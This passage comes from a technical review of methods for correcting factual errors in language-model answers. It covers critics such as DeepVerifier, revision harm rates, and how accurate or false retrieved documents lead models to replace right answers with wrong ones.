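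| | Granite 4.0 small | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| | GPT-OSS-120B | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.67 |

FactCorrector raised precision in eleven of the twelve rows, but the gains were small for the history answers, most of which had few errors to correct. On VELI5, three of the four models did about as well without retrieved evidence. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues suggest that the models' training data may have included similar Reddit discussions. Some of the planted errors are also easy to spot, such as the claim that Bitcoin's creator stayed anonymous "by using his real name".

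The biographies are a better test of retrieval, because rewriting from the model's own knowledge helped much less there. But a single rewrite using documents for the question did nearly as well as FactCorrector when the model was Mixtral, and better when it was Llama or GPT-OSS.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues describe FactCorrector's lead over the other methods as consistent and statistically significant, but their tests only partly support this. At the usual 5% level, its gain in precision was significantly larger than RAC's in four of the twelve rows, and in three of the twelve it was significantly larger than the gain from rewriting with documents for the question.

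The scores also come from the same critic that guided the edits, running on the same model. The biographies are identical in all four rows, but their measured precision ranges from 0.56 to 0.72 depending on which model checked them.

Longer revisions account for part of the rise in precision. With Mixtral on VELI5, the average answer grew from 8 claims to 15. At a precision of 0.70, a draft with 8 claims has about 5.6 supported ones. Adding seven supported claims and correcting nothing would raise its precision to 12.6/15, or 0.84, which is more than halfway to the measured 0.93. One three-sentence draft contained the false claim that polarized sunlight would produce no rainbow. The revision corrected this, but it also added explanations of internal reflection and the angles at which raindrops polarize light, which may be useful to a reader but are not corrections.

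### How many true claims the revision damages

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues measured harm directly using CONFLICTS, a set of 100 true claims, each paired with one passage that supports it and one that contradicts it. Because the claims are all true, any change of meaning is a mistake. A separate model, DeepSeek-3.2, judged whether each claim had kept its meaning.

Of 100 claims, FactCorrector preserved between 60 (with Llama 3.3 70B) and 97 (with Granite 4.0 tiny), for harm rates of 40% and 3% respectively. RAC preserved between 73 and 89. Averaged over five models, RAC preserved slightly more, 82 to FactCorrector's 78. A system that never edits would preserve all 100, so a high score means little unless the system also has a good correction rate.

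The graph contains little information in this test. With one passage on each side and equal priors, the formula labels a claim true whenever the model assigns a higher probability to entailment than to contradiction.

FactCorrector is also instructed to give an answer that reflects all the passages, even if they conflict. In one example from the prompt, "George has three siblings" becomes "Either George has three siblings, or George has four siblings." Some of the changes on CONFLICTS may be hedges like this rather than reversals. Hedging is reasonable when the evidence is evenly divided, but it still weakens a true statement.

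A human study of 30 VELI5 answers gives a more realistic picture. The average draft had 2.3 wrong claims and 4.4 right ones. Annotators judged that FactCorrector corrected 67.4% of the wrong claims. They judged that it fully preserved 60.9% of the right ones, partially preserved 9.2% and failed to preserve 27.7%. They rejected the remaining 2.3% as invalid.

The annotators judged factual content, so a claim that was merely reworded should still count as preserved. But "not preserved" covers both claims that the revision dropped and claims that it made false. For an average answer, the percentages work out roughly as follows:

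- Wrong claims corrected: 2.3 × 0.674 = 1.6
- Wrong claims left uncorrected or badly corrected: 2.3 × 0.264 = 0.6
- Right claims not preserved: 4.4 × 0.277 = 1.2

FactCorrector thus lost about three right claims for every four wrong ones it corrected. How bad this is depends on what happened to the lost claims. About 66% of the claims in the average draft were right. If the revision simply dropped the lost claims, this share rises to about 88%. If it made them all false, it rises only to about 72%. (Both figures leave out newly added material and count partially preserved claims as right.)

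Most of the losses were probably omissions. The prompt instructs the model not to copy the original answer and lists only the claims that failed the check, so the model can follow it without keeping the claims that passed. RAC avoids this by listing the claims to keep, and RARR by editing the original text.

Omitting a right claim matters if the user needed it, and the annotators rated only 3% of the right claims irrelevant to the question. If we count every lost claim as an error, the break-even rule for short answers also applies here. At a correction rate of 67.4% and a harm rate of 27.7%, revision reduces errors only when fewer than about 71% of the draft's claims are right. For three of the four models, the share of right claims in the history answers is well above that. The correction and harm rates are rough because they come from only 30 answers, and the standard error of the harm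 rate is about 5 percentage points.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues offer VELI5 as training data for new correction models. Its reference corrections are FactCorrector's own output, so a model trained on them may also learn to drop true claims along with false ones.

### Deleting unsupported claims instead of editing them

A simpler editor could delete every claim that the evidence doesn't support. This avoids inventing a wrong replacement and automatically raises factual precision. But evidence may be missing for true claims as well as false ones.

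For the history answers, FactReasoner with Llama 3.1 70B left about 10 of the average 22 claims undecided when it searched Wikipedia, but only 3 when it searched Google. Deleting undecided claims would therefore remove almost half of the same answer with Wikipedia and about a seventh with Google. Deletion could also remove obvious truths. Gao and colleagues found that searches for a claim such as "Video games require electricity" tend to return pages on related topics, because few people write down something so obvious.

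An editor that keeps every undecided claim may keep many false ones. Annotators found about 11 unsupported claims in each of the biographies. Using Wikipedia, FactReasoner marked only 2 claims as contradicted and 9 as undecided. These counts suggest that an editor that acts only on contradictions would miss most of the errors. RARR has this weakness, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it keeps some invented claims it should remove.

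RAC also keeps claims that the documents don't mention. Li and Flanigan tried deleting them in preliminary tests and got worse results. FactCorrector deletes them, but it searches for evidence on each claim separately, so it should leave fewer true claims without evidence. Deletion is safer when the search is thorough, and when a missing detail would do less harm than a false one, as with a drug dose.

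A system can also attach corrections to the draft without changing it. *CAAFC* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) splits a text into claims, looks for dated primary sources, and writes a justification that lists the errors, corrects them and links to the evidence. If a correction is wrong, the reader can still see the original claim, but has to decide which to believe.

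## Turning evidence into a written critique

FactCorrector and RAC give the model that writes the revision (the reviser) a list of claims to correct. This list is a simple critique, because another model (the critic) has already compared the draft with the evidence. A fuller critique can also explain why an answer looks wrong, name a better source, or describe how to search differently. With a critique, the reviser has less to read, but it depends on the critic having read the evidence correctly.

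### Early critics, with and without outside tools

*Check Your Facts and Try Again* (Peng et al., 2023) describes one of the first such systems, LLM-Augmenter. The program fetched evidence, and ChatGPT wrote an answer from it. A checking module then scored the answer, for instance by how many words it shared with the evidence. If the score was too low, ChatGPT wrote feedback on the problem, the program added the feedback to the prompt, and ChatGPT tried again. Evidence and feedback both raised the scores, but an answer written without the evidence is bound to score badly on word overlap with it.

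CRITIC, which Gou and colleagues introduced the same year, checks a model's draft using Google for questions of fact and a Python interpreter for arithmetic. The model writes a critique from the results, revises the draft, and can repeat the cycle. When Gou and colleagues removed the tools, so that the model had to criticize its draft from memory, the gains were modest at best and some scores fell.

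Huang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about reasoning problems later in 2023, in the study where GPT-4's right answers fell from 191 to 183. They also found that some earlier reports of successful self-correction had used the known right answer to decide when the model should stop revising. Such a program can't harm a right draft, because it never asks the model to revise one, but it works only on questions whose answers are already known.

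### How much a specific critique helps

By 2025, models had become much better at reasoning, so the old result needed retesting. In *REFINEBENCH*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including mathematics, law and the humanities. Each problem has a checklist of roughly ten yes/no questions about what a good answer contains, and GPT-4.1 marks each answer against it. Over five turns, a model either decides for itself what to improve (self-refinement) or receives the checklist items that its last answer failed (guided refinement).

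Self-refinement improved scores very little. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.3% and gained 1.8 points over the five turns, while DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1. With guidance, Claude Opus 4.1 rose by 79.7 points to 98.4%, and most of the other large models passed 90%. Llama 3.1 8B gained only 28.7 points, so a small model may be unable to correct an answer even when told what is missing.

Lee and colleagues conclude that models struggle mainly to find what needs fixing. This supports using a critic, but guided refinement shows the most that a critic could achieve, because its feedback comes from the same checklist used to score the answer. Unlike feedback from a critic working from search results, this feedback is nearly always right, covers everything that affects the score, and can reveal part of the answer.

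Self-refinement does sometimes help. Claude Sonnet 4 improved its answers to problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, though it gained only 0.8 points on RefineBench. A model can check a calculation by redoing it, but rereading its own answer won't give it a release date it never learned. The models in this comparison are about a year old, and newer ones may find more of their own mistakes.

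### How DeepVerifier builds a critique

Wan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification*, built DeepVerifier, a critic for research agents. These agents are models that search the web, open pages and run code over many steps before they answer. In the runs they collected, an agent took 33 steps on average and processed 8.2 million tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word), which is far too much to give a critic in one prompt.

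They first worked out where such agents go wrong. They ran Cognitive Kernel-Pro, an open-source agent, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 90 tasks, and it failed slightly more than half of them. Two annotators compared each failed run with a human solution and noted every specific mistake. After merging duplicates, they had 555 mistakes, or about 12 per failed run. On average, 63% of the mistakes that one annotator noted overlapped with the other's, so the list depends partly on who made it.

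Wan and colleagues grouped the mistakes into five classes and thirteen subclasses. The largest class is mistakes in finding sources, including relying on the wrong evidence and searching too generally. The next largest is mistakes in reasoning, including premature conclusions, misreadings and overconfident claims. The other three classes are misunderstanding the problem, failed actions and running out of steps.

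DeepVerifier uses this list to decide what to check:

1. A model summarizes the run. For each step it records the source that the agent visited and the information it found there, without interpreting either.
2. The model looks through the summary for behaviour that matches a known type of failure, and explains each match briefly.
3. It writes up to three follow-up questions about the suspicious points. Each question concerns a particular source, such as whether a page really contains the figure that the agent took from it.
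4. A second agent answers the questions one at a time, using new web searches where necessary.
5. A judge model reads the summary, the suspected errors and the new answers. It explains its verdict and gives a score from 1 (entirely incorrect) to 4 (entirely correct).
6. If the score is 1 or 2, a model writes a short reflection and no more than three instructions for a retry. It can also suggest an answer if the collected information contains one.

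The cycle repeats until the judge accepts an answer or the agent reaches the limit on retries.

Suppose a user asks for a researcher's earliest publication and the agent takes it from an incomplete secondary source, an error that Wan and colleagues describe. The summary would show which page the agent used, and the failure list would mark it as a weak source. The follow-up question might then be, "What is the earliest entry on the researcher's own publication list?" This is much easier to answer than the original question because the researcher has already been found and the doubt narrowed down.

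*Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2026) also starts from the idea that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Using a modest amount of extra compute for a verifier raised the scores of open models such as GLM-4.5 by up to 20 points on benchmarks such as BrowseComp, where the answers are very hard to find.

### How often the critic is right

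Precision is the share of a critic's rejected answers that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the critic rejects. Wan and colleagues measured both on the web-browsing questions in GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants. They also tested a judge that makes no new searches, and an agent that can search but checks the whole answer at once instead of splitting the work into small questions.

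They publish only percentages, but these are consistent with a set of 90 answers, 42 wrong and 48 right. The counts in the table are calculated from those totals.

| Critic | Precision | Recall | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepVerifier | 75.0% | 71.4% | 30 of 42 | 10 of 48 |
| Without new searches | 100% | 14.3% | 6 of 42 | 0 of 48 |
| Without small questions | 87.0% | 47.6% | 20 of 42 | 3 of 48 |

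When the judge ran no new searches, it caught obvious failures, such as a crashed program, but accepted nearly everything else. This fits the list of failures, because if an agent's most common mistake is consulting the wrong source, a judge that only rereads the agent's findings is unlikely to detect it.

Without small questions, the checking agent tended to solve the whole task again. Wan and colleagues observed that it could then make the same reasoning errors as the first agent. Both agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a repeated error isn't surprising.

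DeepVerifier found the most errors, but it also rejected the largest number of correct answers, about 21% of them. The test had only 48 correct answers, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 34%.

### What the false rejections cost

A precision of 75% means that a quarter of the rejected answers are correct. A false rejection does no harm if the agent checks its answer again and keeps it, so the damage depends on how readily the agent abandons a correct answer.

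Let *r* be the critic's recall and *f* the share of right answers that it rejects. Let *m* be the share of rejected wrong answers that the agent then puts right, and *g* the share of rejected right answers that it then gets wrong. If the agent revises only rejected answers, the correction rate and the harm rate are

*c* = *r* × *m*  and  *h* = *f* × *g*

For DeepVerifier, *c* = 0.714*m* and *h* = 0.208*g*. Over the 90 answers, one round of feedback corrects 30*m* wrong answers and breaks 10*g* right ones, so it helps only if *m* is more than a third of *g*. If an agent abandons every rejected answer, it loses all 10 rejected answers that were right, so it has to correct more than 10 of the 30 wrong ones for a net gain.

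The next table applies this to all three critics, with invented values of *m* and *g*. It shows the net change in right answers out of 90.

| Agent's response to rejection | DeepVerifier | Without new searches | Without small questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects 50% of wrong answers, spoils 20% of right ones | +13.0 | +3.0 | +9.4 |
| Corrects 30%, spoils 60% | +3.0 | +1.8 | +4.2 |
| Corrects 20%, spoils 80% | −2.0 | +1.2 | +1.6 |

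DeepVerifier is the best critic for an agent that tends to keep its correct answers when they are rejected, and the worst for one that easily abandons them. It beats the version without small questions only when *m* is more than 0.7 times *g*. This assumes that all three critics write equally useful critiques, though DeepVerifier's may well be more useful because they draw on specific findings. Wan and colleagues compare the critics by F1, which combines precision and recall and gives DeepVerifier a lead of 12 to 48 points. But F1 doesn't measure how the agent responds to a rejection, so the critic with the highest F1 can still be the wrong choice.

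Parts of DeepVerifier's design probably make *g* higher. Scores of 1 and 2 lead to the same retry, so the judge's doubts about a "mostly incorrect" answer are lost. The prompt for writing the retry instructions describes the answer as "a wrong answer given by an agent" and asks for help in reaching the correct one. It gives the model no reason to suggest that the agent keep its answer if it passes another check.

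Precision also depends on how many of the answers were right to begin with. If *a* is that share, then

precision = (1 − *a*)*r* / [(1 − *a*)*r* + *a* × *f*]

In the test, 53% of the answers were right. If we keep *r* and *f* the same and raise *a* to 90%, the critic correctly rejects 7.1% of all answers and wrongly rejects 18.8%, and its precision drops from 75% to 28%. Once more than about 77% of the answers are right, most of its rejections are mistakes. A developer who moves a critic to a stronger agent therefore can't rely on the precision measured with the weaker agent.

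### Gains and losses over repeated rounds

Wan and colleagues let DeepVerifier send answers back for up to ten rounds. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, accuracy on all 165 GAIA questions rose from about 52% to a peak of 60.1% in the fourth round, then ended at about 59%. The table shows the gains over the agent's first answers in percentage points. XBench-DeepSearch is a Chinese benchmark for search and tool use.

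| Questions | Agent's model | Gain at the best round | Gain after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, all | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.9 | 6.7 |
| GAIA, web browsing | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 12.2 | 11.1 |
| GAIA, files, reasoning and other tasks | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| GAIA, all | GPT-4.1 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| XBench-DeepSearch | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| BrowseComp | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0 | 4.0 |

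The gain after ten rounds is the safer figure, because Wan and colleagues could identify the best round only after scoring all of them. The agent improves most on the web questions, where new searches have the most to offer, getting ten more right out of 90. Wan and colleagues take the GPT-4.1 result as confirmation that the method works with other models, but the gain there is only about four or five questions. All these gains are measured against the first answer, so they include any improvement the agent would have made by trying again without a critique.

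Wan and colleagues report that feedback corrected many wrong answers in the early rounds but soon corrected fewer. Changes from right to wrong were less common but continued throughout. On XBench-DeepSearch, accuracy rose from 41% to 47% in two rounds and fell back to 41% in the third. At least 6 of every 47 right answers must have turned wrong in that third round, and more if the agent also corrected any wrong ones.

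This is partly because the agent never revisits an answer once the judge accepts it, so any wrong answer the judge accepts stays wrong. In the test on 90 answers, the judge would have accepted 12 of the 42 wrong ones at the first check. The wrong answers that remain in the loop are increasingly ones the agent can't fix. The judge may also reject answers that the agent has just corrected.

*Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern when models revise their own answers without outside evidence. Six mostly small models had up to five rounds of revision. When they wrote free text, the early changes were often corrections, but later rounds turned more right answers wrong. When they chose from a fixed list of options, they changed few answers in either direction. In both studies, later rounds added risk and little benefit, which is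 a reason to stop after a few.

### Training a smaller model to criticize

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the checking in most of these tests, and smaller open models are worse at it. Wan and colleagues therefore used DeepVerifier to produce training examples. They collected 400 answers from the research agent, had DeepVerifier check them, and kept only the checks that accepted a right answer or rejected a wrong one. They then balanced the two kinds and released the resulting 4,646 examples as DeepVerifier-4K.

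They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on a mixture of these examples and the existing training data for Cognitive Kernel-Pro. With DeepVerifier's feedback loop, the model scored 32.2% on GAIA, 5.5 points more than without feedback. A model trained only on the existing data gained 2.6 points from feedback. The difference between the two gains is about five questions out of 165, which is encouraging but far from conclusive.

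Keeping only correct verdicts removes false rejections from the training data. But a verdict can be correct for a bad reason. For instance, the judge might reject a wrong date because it misread the page. This filter would keep that example, and the small model would learn from the misreading.

### Criticizing findings before the final answer

DeepVerifier runs only after the agent has an answer, when one early mistake may already have spoiled everything that followed. *PANINI-DR* (Turali, Rajesh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the age of the US president's wife when the Camp David Accords were signed. An agent that takes Ronald Reagan to be the president at the time will give the wrong woman's age, even if it looks up her birth date and does the arithmetic correctly.

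The PANINI-DR system splits the question into parts and checks each finding before using it in the next search. A critic decides whether the cited passages support the finding and rule out plausible alternatives. In this example, Reagan fails this check because he wasn't in office at the signing. The critic explains what is missing or ambiguous, and the researching agent can search again or change its answer, up to five times per assignment.

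This checking raised accuracy by 16 points, or 24 questions, on 150 BrowseComp-Plus questions split equally into easy, medium and hard and answered from a fixed collection of documents. The comparison is better controlled than DeepVerifier's because the rest of the system stayed the same, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the written critique. The version without the critic also lacked some automatic citation checks and had no feedback to prompt further searches. Turali and colleagues tested only one underlying model, GPT-OSS-120B, and found that allowing more checks did not consistently improve the answers.

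They also found that, of 101 findings the critic approved after rejecting an earlier version, 77 had a different answer or different sources. In one case, the critic rejected a film editor's surname, and the agent then gave a full name, which the credits of both films in question confirmed. The critic approved the other 24 with the same answer and sources, so either the rejection or the approval must have been a mistake, unless another finding had changed the context in the meantime.

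### Critiques compared with raw documents

A critic that read the "Grace and Frankie" passage correctly could have told the reviser to keep March 24, 2017. But if the critic had mixed up the seasons and written that season 3 came out on January 19, 2018, a reviser given only that sentence could not have discovered the mistake.

A critique mainly changes which model reads the evidence, so it is useful if the critic reads better than the reviser would. The critic might do so because it is a stronger model or because its task is easier, as when a DeepVerifier question concerns one figure on one page. There is little reason to expect a better reading if the same model reads the same passage to answer the same question.

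When a short question comes with ten passages, the reviser can read them all itself. A research agent can't reread 8.2 million tokens of its own history, so it needs some kind of summary, and three instructions are easier to follow than a long report. But a summary can leave out the detail that would have justified the original answer.

There is little direct evidence on which form of feedback works better. The closest comparison is between FactCorrector and a single rewrite based on documents retrieved using the question. FactCorrector's gain was significantly larger in only three of twelve cases, and the two methods used different documents, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the critique.

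A developer can give the reviser both a critique and access to its source, so the reviser can compare the two. FactCorrector supplies the passages linked to each false claim, and DeepVerifier's instructions can name a page for the agent to open. This is a safeguard only if the reviser makes the comparison. In Tang and Lin's experiment, models gave up some right answers when told that a specialist disagreed, even though they had been given the evidence.

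## How retrieved documents turn a right answer wrong

An accurate document can lead a model to replace a right answer with a wrong one. One model lost the right date for "Grace and Frankie" after reading an accurate passage, and another changed its answer from Anne Boleyn to Anne of Cleves after reading an accurate film summary. Outdated pages, short extracts and plain errors can have the same effect. A system that checks only whether its sources are true will miss many of these cases.

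### Five kinds of misleading evidence

In *DRAGged into Conflicts*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) collected 458 questions, with about nine Google results each, to study how sources disagree. Their material also includes a real example of each kind of misleading evidence.

| What is wrong with the evidence | Question | What the search found | What the question needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off the topic | Where do peaches come from? | A writer's praise for the peaches of a farm in Placerville, California | Peaches originated in China |
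| A neighbouring fact | When did the Titanic set sail? | The ship's arrival at Queenstown, Ireland, on April 11, 1912 | It left Southampton on April 10 |
| Outdated | How many countries have recognized same-sex marriage? | Totals of 35, 37 and 38, depending on the page's date | The newest total |
| Incomplete | When did Toyota first come? | Short extracts with 1933, 1937 and 1955 | What happened in each year |
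| False | When did season 5 of "Prison Break" come out? | A release date of May 30, 2017 | The season began on April 4, 2017 |

An off-topic page is usually the easiest to recognize, because it shares words with the question but doesn't answer it. It does harm when a model still takes an answer from it, such as "Placerville".

An outdated page was correct when it was written, so often the only sign of a problem is its date. If the draft answer is outdated too, an old page can seem to confirm it. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models, without retrieval, on 8,746 changes of office-holder, such as a new head of government or chief executive. In some cases the model had learned both names but defaulted to the older one. Putting a date at the start of the question produced the newer name in 61 to 81% of those cases, so adding a date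 may be enough to correct this kind of draft.

The Toyota extracts give dates without context, but the full articles show that the dates belong to different events, such as the release of the first cars. Cattan and colleagues therefore gave the models a longer passage from each page as well as Google's short extract. CounterRefine, Huang and Deng's system, works from short web extracts, so it risks missing such context.

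The false date for "Prison Break" probably came from mixing up two related facts, since another page in the results gives May 30, 2017 as the date of the season's last episode. The search results contained misinformation for only 5 of the 458 questions, compared with 62 where some of the sources were outdated. Cattan and colleagues think search engines keep most bad pages out of the top ten. But they chose questions that were likely to produce disagreement, so these counts don't show how common each problem is in ordinary searches.

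Searches sometimes return false pages. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) recall headlines about Google's AI summaries advising people to eat rocks and put glue on pizza, presumably because the search had found mistaken or satirical pages. Some people exploit the same weakness by planting false pages.

### Why a close match can be the most dangerous

Huang and Deng publish three of the eight cases in which CounterRefine made a right answer wrong.

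| Question | Draft | Revision | What the new evidence was about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appointed Mirza Hameedullah Beg Chief Justice of India in 1977? | Fakhruddin Ali Ahmed | Indira Gandhi | The government behind the promotion, rather than the president who made the appointment |
| On what date was the municipality of Arboletes, Colombia, founded? | 1920 | August 1958 | The creation of the municipality, rather than the original founding on July 20, 1920 |
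| On what date did the boxer Manny Pacquiao marry Jinkee Jamora? | May 10, 1999 | May 10, 2000 | A noisy timeline |

The Arboletes revision is easy to excuse, because the question asks about the municipality and the new evidence gave the date it became one. In Pacquiao's case, the timeline may have contained a wrong year, or the model may have matched the wedding with the wrong entry, as happened with the seasons of "Grace and Frankie". Huang and Deng conclude that most of the harmful revisions came from confusing closely related facts or events, even though the system had enough evidence.

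Documents about people who share a name cause the same problem. *Who's Who* (2024) collects questions about such people from Wikipedia, where an article can be correct about its own subject but misleading when the question is about someone else with that name.

Misleading passages match the question closely and contain an answer of the right type. A search for a town's founding date finds another date from the town's history, and a search for the person behind an appointment finds another powerful politician of the time. Models are much better at rejecting an answer of the wrong type. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, replaced numbers and dates in passages with names. On questions like those in its training data, their model kept the original answer at least 83% of the time.

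Models may also pick out a suitable name regardless of what the passage states about it. In 2022, Hung-Ting Chen and two colleagues altered some passages so that the text no longer supported an answer. According to *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024), the models largely ignored the change in meaning and still gave a name from the passages.

Checking the source doesn't help much here, since the page can be accurate, current and well edited. CounterRefine checks that the words of a new answer appear in the evidence, but "Indira Gandhi" can pass that check. To catch the error, a system would have to determine whether the passage names the person who made the appointment, which is harder than determining whether the passage is about the appointment.

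### Three older experiments that seem to disagree

A knowledge conflict occurs when a retrieved document contradicts the answer a model would give without it. Early experiments on these conflicts gave very different impressions of how models respond.

In 2021, Longpre and colleagues trained T5, an early language model from Google, to answer questions from one retrieved passage. They then replaced the answer in the passage with another of the same type. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, but the model still answered "Germany". It gave the original answer up to 20% of the time after training on Natural Questions, and up to 75% after training on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles. Researchers at the time worried that models relied too much on their training.

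Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that such replacements were too clumsy. One of their own replacements produced a passage in which London was the capital of the USA and had the Washington Monument. ChatGPT still answered Washington, D.C., perhaps because the monument revealed the change. Xie and colleagues then had ChatGPT write new passages supporting a different answer. Models readily accepted these passages when given no other evidence, but tended to keep their original answer when also given evidence for it.

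Wu and colleagues used 1,294 questions on drug doses, news, sports records and other subjects, each with a real document, and changed the answers in the documents by varying amounts. The first three columns of figures below, all in percentages, cover questions that the model answered correctly on its own before it was given a document with a wrong answer. The last column, also in percentages, covers questions that it answered wrongly on its own before it was given a document with the right answer.

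| Model | Kept its right answer | Took the document's false answer | Gave some other answer | Took the right answer from a true document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5 | 31.3 | 10.2 | 90.1 |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6 | 40.1 | 16.3 | 88.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 38.8 | 49.0 | 12.2 | 86.0 |
| GPT-4o | 32.7 | 60.8 | 6.5 | 90.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7 | 62.6 | 13.7 | 84.1 |
| Llama 3 | 20.8 | 52.9 | 26.3 | 79.3 |

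When shown a false document, GPT-4o changed about two thirds of its right answers to wrong ones, and Claude Opus about two fifths. The two models were almost equally good at using a true document to correct a wrong answer, so Opus's greater resistance to false documents didn't lead to fewer corrections.

The three experiments conflict less than they seem to. T5 kept the old answers mainly when it had been trained on them. Longpre and colleagues looked at the cases in which it gave either the old answer or the new one. It gave the old answer in 27% of these when that answer had appeared in the training questions, and in only 1.5% when it hadn't. The later experiments used general-purpose models without first training them on the test questions.

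How well the false answer fits the rest of the passage also matters, but it can't be the whole explanation. Wu and colleagues changed single values in real documents, and models often followed those too. Their false answers were often more plausible than a war with Taiwan. When asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document, although the right answer was 30 mg. It accepted an altered document that gave 45 mg but went back to 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg. Models generally accepted false values less often the further they were from the model's own answer. Small errors are therefore the most likely to be accepted, and a neighbouring fact often differs only slightly from the right answer.

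The percentages also cover different sets of questions. Longpre and colleagues counted questions that T5 had answered correctly from the unaltered passage. Xie and colleagues counted questions on which the model had a firm answer, right or wrong. Only Wu and colleagues started with questions the model had answered correctly without retrieved documents, so only their figures estimate how often such documents turn a right answer wrong.

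### How newer models respond to one false sentence

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested five newer models on 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. The only evidence for each question was one sentence with a false answer, for instance that John Farrow directed "Breaking Bad", a series made decades after his death.

The table shows how often each model gave the false answer, in percent. In the second and third columns of figures, the model could also see its own closed-book draft. The last column comes from a test on 100 of the questions.

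| Model | False sentence alone | Draft quoted in the same message | Draft as the model's own earlier reply | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 94.2 | 85.1 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 98.2 | 84.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 97.1 | 96.0 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 80.2 | 53.4 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 70.0 | 72.5 | 50.6 |

So even a sentence with no supporting detail misled most of these models. The figures may be somewhat too high, because the scoring searches each reply for a matching name and can count replies that mention the name only to reject it.

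Quoting the draft in the same message makes the prompt resemble that of a simple revision system. For this version, Jeripity Venkata also counted the right drafts separately. GPT-5.5 gave up 98.2% of its right answers, Gemini 96.2%, Claude 93.2%, DeepSeek 77.5% and Llama 56.6%. These harm rates are for an extreme case, in which all the evidence is false and nothing else in the prompt supports the draft.

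Claude and GPT-5.5 resisted more often when the draft appeared as their own earlier reply. Jeripity Venkata attributes this to the structure of the conversation. But this was also the only version in which the user's message began by saying that a new source disagreed, and that warning may have made the models more careful.

Models also tended to adopt false answers less often when they were more confident in their own. Jeripity Venkata used a subject's Wikipedia page views as a rough measure of how often a model had met the fact in training. When the draft was presented as an earlier reply, GPT-5.5 gave the false answer on 94.6% of questions about obscure subjects and 71.0% of those about famous ones. (The paper's discussion gives 94.6% for the famous ones, which contradicts its own results.) For Llama, the figures were 84.6% and 53.8%. When the models saw only the false sentence, Llama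 was clearly less likely to give the false answer about famous subjects, but fame made little difference for the other models. Wu and colleagues measured confidence more directly, using the probability that a model assigned to its closed-book answer. The higher this probability was, the less often the model adopted the document's answer.

The instruction mattered most for four of the five models. When told to use only the document, all five gave its false answer essentially every time. When told that the document might contain errors and that they should use their own knowledge, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini hardly ever gave that answer. *Task Matters* (2025) had already distinguished tasks that call for the document from tasks that call for the model's own knowledge. The result suggests that these three models can set a false sentence aside but normally assume the user wants them to work from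 it. That is often a reasonable guess, because a user who supplies a statement and then asks a question about it may well want an answer based on that statement.

Telling a model to ignore the document doesn't work for a revision system, because the model would then ignore true documents too. Jeripity Venkata tested only false sentences, so the experiment can't show which wording best separates true evidence from false.

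### Several sources at once

A search normally returns several documents, which affects whether a model changes its answer. In Xie and colleagues' experiment, models kept their answers when some of the evidence supported them. Searching with the draft may return a mixture of supporting and conflicting documents, which makes the model more likely to keep its draft, whether the draft is right or wrong.

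Wu and colleagues added four documents per question, chosen for their similarity to the query, and retested GPT-4o and Claude Opus. Both models adopted the false answer less often, but their overall accuracy fell because they more often gave an answer that matched neither the altered document nor their own knowledge. Perhaps they picked up related facts from the added documents.

Agreement among sources should count as evidence if the sources are independent. Jeripity Venkata, citing 2022 work by Hung-Ting Chen and colleagues, reports that models rely very little on memory when they have many supporting passages. That is reassuring if the passages come from separate observers. But ten pages that copied one wrong date provide no more evidence than a single page, and a model that reads only the copied text may have no way to tell that the pages share a source.

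Cattan and colleagues gave the models real search results, and the models did much better than with a single false document. For the 228 questions with one right answer, 87 to 92% of the replies contained it, depending on the model. Most of the search results were probably sound. The experiment doesn't show how often the results turned a right answer wrong, because Cattan and colleagues didn't record what the models would have answered without them. Their measure is also lenient, since it counts a reply as correct if the right answer appears anywhere in it. One reply stated that season 5 of "Prison Break" premiered on April 4, 2017 and that the season was released on May 30, so it contains the right date but leaves the reader unable to tell which one to use.

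They therefore also judged how the replies handled disagreement. A good reply uses the newest figure when some sources are outdated and presents both sides when experts disagree. With an ordinary prompt, only 59 to 68% of replies met this standard. Telling the model which kind of conflict it faced raised the share to 88 to 91%, but hardly changed the share of replies with the right answer.

A deployed system isn't told what kind of conflict its sources contain, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, identified the kind correctly only 65% of the time. Having the model guess the kind before answering still improved its handling of disagreement by an average of 9 points. The models often hedged unnecessarily when the sources agreed or differed only because some were old. In a revision system, this hedging could turn a plain, correct draft into a list of possible answers.

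### Asking the model to look for conflicts

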